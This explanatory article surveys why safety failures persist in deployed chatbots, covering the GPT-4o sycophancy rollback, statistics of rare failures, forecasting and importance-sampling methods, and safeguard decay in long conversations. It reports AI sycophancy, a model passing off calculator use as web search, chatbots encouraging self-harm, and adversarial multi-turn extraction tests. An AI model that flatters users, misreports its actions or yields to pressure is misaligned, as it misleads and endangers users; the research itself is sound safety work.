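# Why safety failures persist in deployed language models, and whether they are emergent or predictable

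## What does it mean for a safety failure to persist after mitigation?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models to behave safely, test them before release, and add other safeguards. A safeguard is anything intended to prevent harmful output or action, such as safety training, written instructions, a filter or a monitor. Some harmful behaviour still occurs in use, including behaviour the developer tried to prevent.

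One of the best documented cases began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published two explanations that week, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

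### From training to release

Work on a chatbot starts with pretraining. Developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust it until it predicts text well. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant.

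Post-training does that, and it also teaches the model what to refuse. OpenAI described its version in the second post-mortem. The model is first trained on ideal responses written by people or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. These signals can conflict, so the model's behavior depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

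In April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights, apparently intending only a small change. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of a user and of fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

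Developers can also steer a model after training by giving it instructions. ChatGPT receives a system prompt, a text from OpenAI that precedes the user's messages and takes priority over them. Developers can also add filters, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. A filter would probably have caught little in this case, since calling somebody's business plan brilliant involves no forbidden content.

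The second post-mortem describes in unusual detail how OpenAI then tested the candidate model. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, and the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. Expert staff spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

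The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. A sycophancy test was technically feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

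OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers despite the unease of a few experienced people, a decision it has since called wrong. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. But the newspaper's reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. Four employees also told them that the winning version had stood out in the A/B test partly because users came back to it more often each day. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post-mortem suggests, though it was still based on people's judgment rather than measurement.

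*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a stage of operation and monitoring after release, in which people observe, assess and correct a system's behaviour while it runs in a live environment. With GPT-4o, OpenAI found a problem and began correcting it fairly quickly at this stage. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which takes effect without retraining. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

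OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an opt-in trial phase, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to revise how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

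### The same prompt can get different answers

A model usually doesn't give the same reply every time it gets the same message, which makes test results harder to interpret. The model reads its context, which is all the text before its next reply, including instructions and earlier messages. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

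Post-training makes bad responses less likely, but it can still leave some chance of one on any given try. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that the model produces a given behaviour when it answers that exact prompt once. If this probability is 5% for some harmful answer, a tester who tries the prompt once will see nothing wrong 95% of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still see nothing wrong about 60% of the time.

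*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes with temperature and random seed. It tested 876 requests on four small open models, giving each request to each model 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got replies with different labels. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so a tester who asked only once could have judged the model safe or unsafe.

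Those percentages pool several temperatures and include changes from refusal to partial answer, which may be harmless. Some of the flips occurred because the labelling model was inconsistent, and a few because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label. The models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were also far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Most of the instability was in grey areas. Requests for copyrighted text were very unstable, while the 15 requests about self-harm got nearly the same treatment every time. The mechanism carries over to larger models, and perhaps so does Larsen's advice to testers to run each prompt several times, and more often at higher temperatures.

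### What counts as a persistent failure

A persistent failure is a harmful behaviour that still occurs in use after the developer has trained the model or built safeguards to prevent it and tested the result. This definition excludes behaviour that nobody tried to prevent, since no safeguard has failed. It also excludes behaviour that the developer decided to allow, since the model is working as intended, even if critics object to the policy.

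In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using a browser tool to do sums and presenting this to the user as a web search, which the company calls calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as a novel kind of misbehaviour, which puts it closer to the failures that nobody had specifically guarded against. Erotic conversations with ChatGPT, by contrast, can be a result of policy. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would allow them for adult users, so the ones that follow that rule are not safety failures.

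OpenAI had clearly not chosen sycophancy as a policy for the GPT-4o update. Two weeks before the rollout, it had published a new version of its rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under those rules, the assistant should not change its stance merely to agree with the user, and should give constructive criticism when asked. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that the models in use did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI had also trained against sycophancy, since its primary reward signal had been restraining it.

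The testing part fits less well. OpenAI tested the update at length, but never for sycophancy. The model passed a general review that should have included a sycophancy test, so the update is a persistent failure in a somewhat loose sense. It is a useful example partly for that reason, because a reader of the headline results would have seen a model that had passed its checks.

The rollback is also hard to classify, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates, which included the restored version, had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. By then the company knew about the fault and accepted some of it to keep those gains,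 which starts to look like a choice. GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default in August 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) covers one of the lawsuits that followed.

### What a passed test leaves open

A model can pass a test and still fail later for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

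A failure can persist because it is rare. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was so common that users noticed it within hours, but many harmful behaviours occur once in thousands or millions of replies, and a test of ordinary size will usually miss them. Larger tests help up to a point. In 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations to a new model before release and counts how often the model misbehaves. The company says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had sent one message a week, a failure at exactly that rate would have happened 2,500 times a week.

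Another is that everything a user has written so far in a conversation can stay in the context and influence the model's next answer. Many tests consist of one message and one reply, but users can talk to a chatbot for hours, so a safe first reply is weak evidence that later replies will be safe. OpenAI admitted in its first post-mortem that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

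Failures can also persist because the inputs or conditions in training or testing do not match those in use, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. The release checks for GPT-4o were strongest on malicious use. Meanwhile, a growing number of users had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said had not been a primary focus. For those users the danger was that the model was too agreeable, but the safety tests focused on other risks. The A/B test did involve real users, but it recorded whether they liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release do not reliably predict performance or risk afterwards.

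Last, the fix may have left the cause in place. OpenAI blamed the reward signals, which plausibly explains why the April version was so much worse than the one before, but not why the March version was also sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at every major stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on human preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that working only on the preference stage may not be enough.

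In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of sycophancy separately, using multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model already favoured an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and did so more strongly if that person was a professor, so this tendency comes from pretraining. Base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it, but every version with post-training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

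On this second point the two studies seem to conflict, since the base models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. The most likely reason is that the studies challenged the models differently. Yang and colleagues used a series of rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues, who found that base models resisted, asked only "are you sure?". Neither team could examine GPT-4o, and the open models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Still, if sycophancy in GPT-4o had similar causes, removing the thumbs-up signal would have returned the model to its earlier level of flattery and no lower, which is roughly what users got after the rollback.

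People disagree about whether such failures could have been predicted. Some call them emergent, a word with several senses, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, similarly described "new behaviour we hadn't seen before" to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Others say the failures were predictable. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

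## Why do tests miss failures that happen once in a million requests?

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model, checks every reply and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it were 3 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 clean replies would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. Statisticians call 3 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound because at any higher rate the chance of a clean result would be below 5%. For any large set of tests with no failures, the rule of three puts this bound at about three divided by the number of tests.

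A model that fails once in a million requests would pass a test of 1,000 prompts 99.9% of the time. Over a billion requests, it would fail about 1,000 times. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and would have to judge every reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. These failures can appear after release just because the model receives far more requests, even if neither the model nor its users change.

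A test that finds no failures can also fail to show whether a fix worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code for comparing two secret values. The original and retrained models typically both show no failures in 2,000 runs each. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.15% for both, so the test cannot show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had. Developers publish results of this kind. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. How much that figure rules out depends on the number of samples.

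### Why a few prompts can carry most of the risk

So far the arithmetic has used one failure rate for all requests, but prompts differ enormously. Each has its own elicitation probability, p for short. If users send n prompts and the model answers each one once, the chance that it never fails is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is therefore

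1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one prompt elicits a failure, can be high even if every prompt is nearly safe. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%.

Aggregate risk can also come mostly from one prompt. If 9,999 of 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the last has a probability of 5%, the aggregate risk is about 6%, and the last prompt accounts for five-sixths of the expected failures. A tester who picks 1,000 of these prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing that prompt, and will probably get a safe answer even if the sample includes it.

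Real prompts can be at least this uneven. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard, and estimated the elicitation probability of every version. Rewording often changed it by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning a person because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. The second figure is the highest of 25, and the first is too small for anyone to confirm by counting. Still, testing only the original wording would have revealed very little about how Phi-4 responds to people who ask the same thing in other words.

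### Asking the same question many times

Benchmarks usually collect one reply per prompt, often at temperature zero. Larsen's experiment showed that a single reply can mislead. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five small open models, 10,000 times each at temperature 1, and had another model judge every reply.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when asked once, at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
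|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models are within about one percentage point of each other on the ordinary test, but as much as 56 points apart over 10,000 replies.

The judge's mistakes could inflate these results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to give a harmful reply to about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Judge error probably doesn't explain most of the result, though, because the same judge flagged replies from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests. The judge would have to be much less accurate on the other models' replies for its errors to produce the rest of the table.

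Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used fewer repeats but covered a wider range of risks, with about 225 prompts and four models, including GPT-4o. With three replies per prompt at temperature zero, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, and a small group of prompts produced most of the failures. When Broadwater collected 20 to 100 replies per prompt, some prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 replies. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

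Sampling one reply to each of many prompts gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, as long as the prompts and the temperature match real use. Broadwater's conclusion that such shallow testing systematically underestimates risk therefore seems too strong as a claim about averages. But developers can't tell from one reply per prompt which prompts fail some of the time, or how often, and they need this information to find the dangerous ones.

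Very high scores make the problem worse. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts models that are right 99.9% of the time with those that are right 99.999% of the time. Both look nearly perfect on a benchmark, but the 99.9% models fail a hundred times as often. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 tests with no failures to support the 99.999% figure.

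### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast rare failures without running millions of tests. They proposed using the test prompts that come closest to causing a failure to estimate how bad the worst prompts will be once the model is deployed. The method works even if no test prompt has produced a failure.

It starts with the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, which a developer can estimate from many replies or, for one fixed piece of text, calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. The next step turns each p into a score,

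ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Elicitation probabilities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the inner logarithm brings them onto a manageable scale. The outer one ensures that any score, however far someone extrapolates, corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

The developer then ranks the prompts and keeps the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 prompts, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score, about one in 500 the second highest, and about one in 100 the tenth. The developer plots the logarithm of these fractions against the scores and fits a straight line through the ten points using ordinary least squares.

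Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of curves. If it follows the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the fraction of cases above a given level falls almost in a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues argue for this family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. That analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it has to come from checking forecasts.

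Finally, the developer extends the line. Write Q for the score that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The fitted line is

log(1/n) = aQ + b,

and solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's equation 5 has a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a mistake, since the previous equation leads to a plus sign.

Two points are enough for a rough example. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in n raises the score by 0.41, which is the same as dividing −log p by 1.5.

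| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about one time in 60. (With the printed sign of b, the answer would be 99.6%.)

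To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used small sets of these prompts to forecast the worst prompt in larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings they tried for this worst-prompt forecast, some with as few as 100 test prompts, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

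A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% both count as successes. More than a quarter of the forecasts were off by even more. A developer can use such a forecast to judge whether a safeguard probably needs more work, but not to reliably estimate the number of failures.

Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm: the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled replies and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a choice between two listed options may be weak evidence of what a model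 does when it acts freely.

All of these checks drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. The method assumes this, so it accounts for a growing number of requests but not for a change in the kind of request (distribution shift). The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was only about a thousand times the size of its test set. They think the line would extend to billions of requests, but they couldn't test that because they would have needed billions of prompts.

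### When the forecast is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out the structure of the method's errors. An earlier version of their analysis is titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.

Some of the forecast error comes from chance, which usually makes a forecast based on ten scores too high. The method treats the worst of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but on average that prompt is somewhat rarer than its rank suggests. The fitted line therefore overstates how fast danger grows. Overestimating risk is the safer error, and this bias is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

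The real scores may also not follow a straight line. The forecast is too high if they rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The most worrying case is a kind of prompt so rare that the test set contains no examples. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a model likely to comply when it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion requests would contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results then describes only ordinary prompts, and it can greatly underestimate the risk even if it fits them well. No statistical refinement will help if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

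They checked this on about 85,600 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

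Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. In a separate analysis of a similar score on one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst score among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. For several other scores, including reply length, it was mostly too high. A developer can't correct the forecasts with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error changes with the behaviour and the size of the test.

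One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, researchers told a small model never to reveal a password, then sent it prompts that tried to extract the password. The most effective attempts made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the first to forecast the worst failures in the second, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to reveal the password.

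The real prompts from WildChat were harder. A first attempt left the models unable to give normal replies, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer, for example if the leak moves to later in the reply. They have tested the idea only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

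### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Testers can try to estimate a failure rate by extrapolation, without observing any failures, or they can use importance sampling, an older technique from statistics, to produce failures on purpose and correct for it. In importance sampling, they sample from a changed version of the situation in which failures are common, and weight each failure by its probability in the real situation divided by its probability in the changed one. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100 from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and 1 in a million from the real one, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

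*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) is an early comparison of ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, and a "failure" was a particular next token. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary testing would almost always have found nothing. Importance sampling, which searched for prompts that led to the token, gave the best estimates. Fitting a curve to the model's internal numbers and using its tail to estimate the probability was less accurate, but still better than ordinary testing.

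Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies. They built an unsafe version of each model, sampled from it, and reweighted the harmful replies. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy, on a set of 20 leading questions.

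These estimates can also replace the fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues used as a stand-in for harm. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split the rewordings at random and different versions of the same request ended up in both groups.

Testers can also estimate how often a rare failure happens by reversing the effect of safety training. Training changes the probability of every token, and a tester who has both the earlier and the later model can reverse that change and exaggerate the reversal until the suppressed failure becomes common. The tester measures the failure rate there and uses the trend to estimate the rate in the later model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used this kind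 of method with Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B showed rare harmful behaviours.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimated both the rate and the trend from a single batch of about 1,000 judged replies, plus a preliminary scan that needs no judging. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting, including rates of only a few in 100,000. That is considerably better than a factor of ten, but the method estimates something narrower, how often one known failure occurs on one known prompt. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one small model.

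Importance sampling can underestimate failure rates for much the same reason that forecasts can. It can reweight only the failures that the unsafe version produces. On one coding task, the failures that Reichherzer and colleagues saw under amplification took none of the forms that the real model's failures took, and reweighting gave about 1% of the true rate. Following the trend back gave an estimate only 31% too high on that task, but on another task its estimate was too low by a factor of about eight.

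The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton worked on the 2025 comparison, wants methods that need no example of the failure. ARC compares the problem to a hash function, a program that scrambles any input into a string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model might likewise have a catastrophic behaviour that no search would uncover. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating that risk from the model's internal workings. So far the evidence for such methods comes from the tiny models, where they performed worse than importance sampling.

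Physicists and chemists have long had to estimate the probability of events too rare to simulate directly, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting their methods. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples replies from the original model, pauses partway through, and uses more of the remaining computation on those that seem likely to end in a failure. The method still has to read the model's internal state to identify those replies.

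Outsiders usually don't have that kind of access to commercial models. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies. The researchers find, for example, the most extreme tenth of cases, then search near those for the most extreme tenth again, and multiply the fractions. Three rounds reach one case in 1,000. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often a model produces extremely long replies, for 12 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, and the researchers caution that the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. To estimate that, a developer needs prompts that resemble what users send, which deployment simulation is meant to provide.

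## How much do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. For example, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point them to a crisis line, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. As the exchange grows, OpenAI wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations and to look for ways to keep them working across separate chats.

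OpenAI didn't say how often this happens or how many messages it takes. Researchers have since tried to measure it, and their results are easier to understand if we separate how safely a model behaves at a given conversation length from how much its behavior worsens as the conversation grows. A new model can be safer than its predecessor at every length and still become less safe as the conversation continues.

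### Conversations that ended in harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the mean was about 82, so the longer half must contain over 90% of the messages.

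The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model check the messages for each one. On a validation sample, the model agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every user message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 for suicidal thoughts and 82 for violent thoughts.

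When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56% of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases, or roughly seven of 69 messages, so the true rate even among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% in others.

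Moore and colleagues measured how many more messages followed each kind of message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, and after the chatbot claimed to be sentient it was over 50% longer. They suggest that safeguards on these topics may degrade over many turns. But declarations of love may also keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both talk longer and invite such replies. These findings don't show that length caused the failures, because the study did not compare replies to similar messages early and late in a conversation.

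The sample was also skewed toward cases where something had gone wrong, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore provides almost no evidence of how common these failures are among ordinary users, though it is good evidence of what they look like in real use.

### Adding earlier messages to the same conversation

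*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested whether newer models would do better in the same situations. It used 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of these users. For every user message in a stretch, the tested model reads the real transcript up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and produces one reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour from a list of 16. The tested model's own replies never become part of the conversation, because the next message always follows the real transcript.

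GPT-5.4 was tested again with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation included, to measure the effect of length. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no earlier messages included and 41.1% of the time with 350.

The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, because a model might just be copying bad replies in the transcript. Each additional 100 messages still lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points. It raised the rate of delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, by about 4 points and expressions of attachment by about 6. Sycophancy and active help with harm did not measurably change.

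The self-harm result is less certain than its decimal places suggest, because it comes from 40 stretches of conversation involving six people. Only conversations with 350 earlier messages could contribute to the second percentage, so the two figures partly compare different conversations. The judge also scored every reply in a stretch, and some of those replies may have answered messages about something else. A reply that fails to discourage self-harm doesn't necessarily encourage it, and in the main test GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm.

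Replaying transcripts can make a model look worse or better than it would in actual use. The tested model inherits a conversation that another chatbot helped create, and a conversation with GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point. On the other hand, GPT-4o produced delusional content 50% of the time when replaying these transcripts, compared with 86% for the original chatbots, most of which were also GPT-4o. Part of that gap arises because the researchers picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, and a new response from the same model will usually look better. But the original chats also took place in a finished product, with instructions and memory that the replay leaves out. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people actually use.

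*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of position more cleanly. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different points in transcripts of psychotherapy and synthetic conversations, up to 200 speaker turns in. Then 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers scored their answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

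The clinicians scored 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Model scores fell as conversations got longer in every model family, including for the larger and newer models, but eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. This was a classification task, though, and recognising suicidal thoughts is only the first step toward a safe reply.

### When the user keeps pressing

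Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied users who are trying to defeat a safeguard, unlike most people in the chat logs. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

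They measured conversation length by depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they followed every branch of a tree in which each side wrote two alternative messages at each step. This gave 2,048 paths, and they repeated the process with ten random seeds. A tree of depth 101 would be too large to run in full, so for the longer test they sampled 2,500 single conversations per model and request.

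| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
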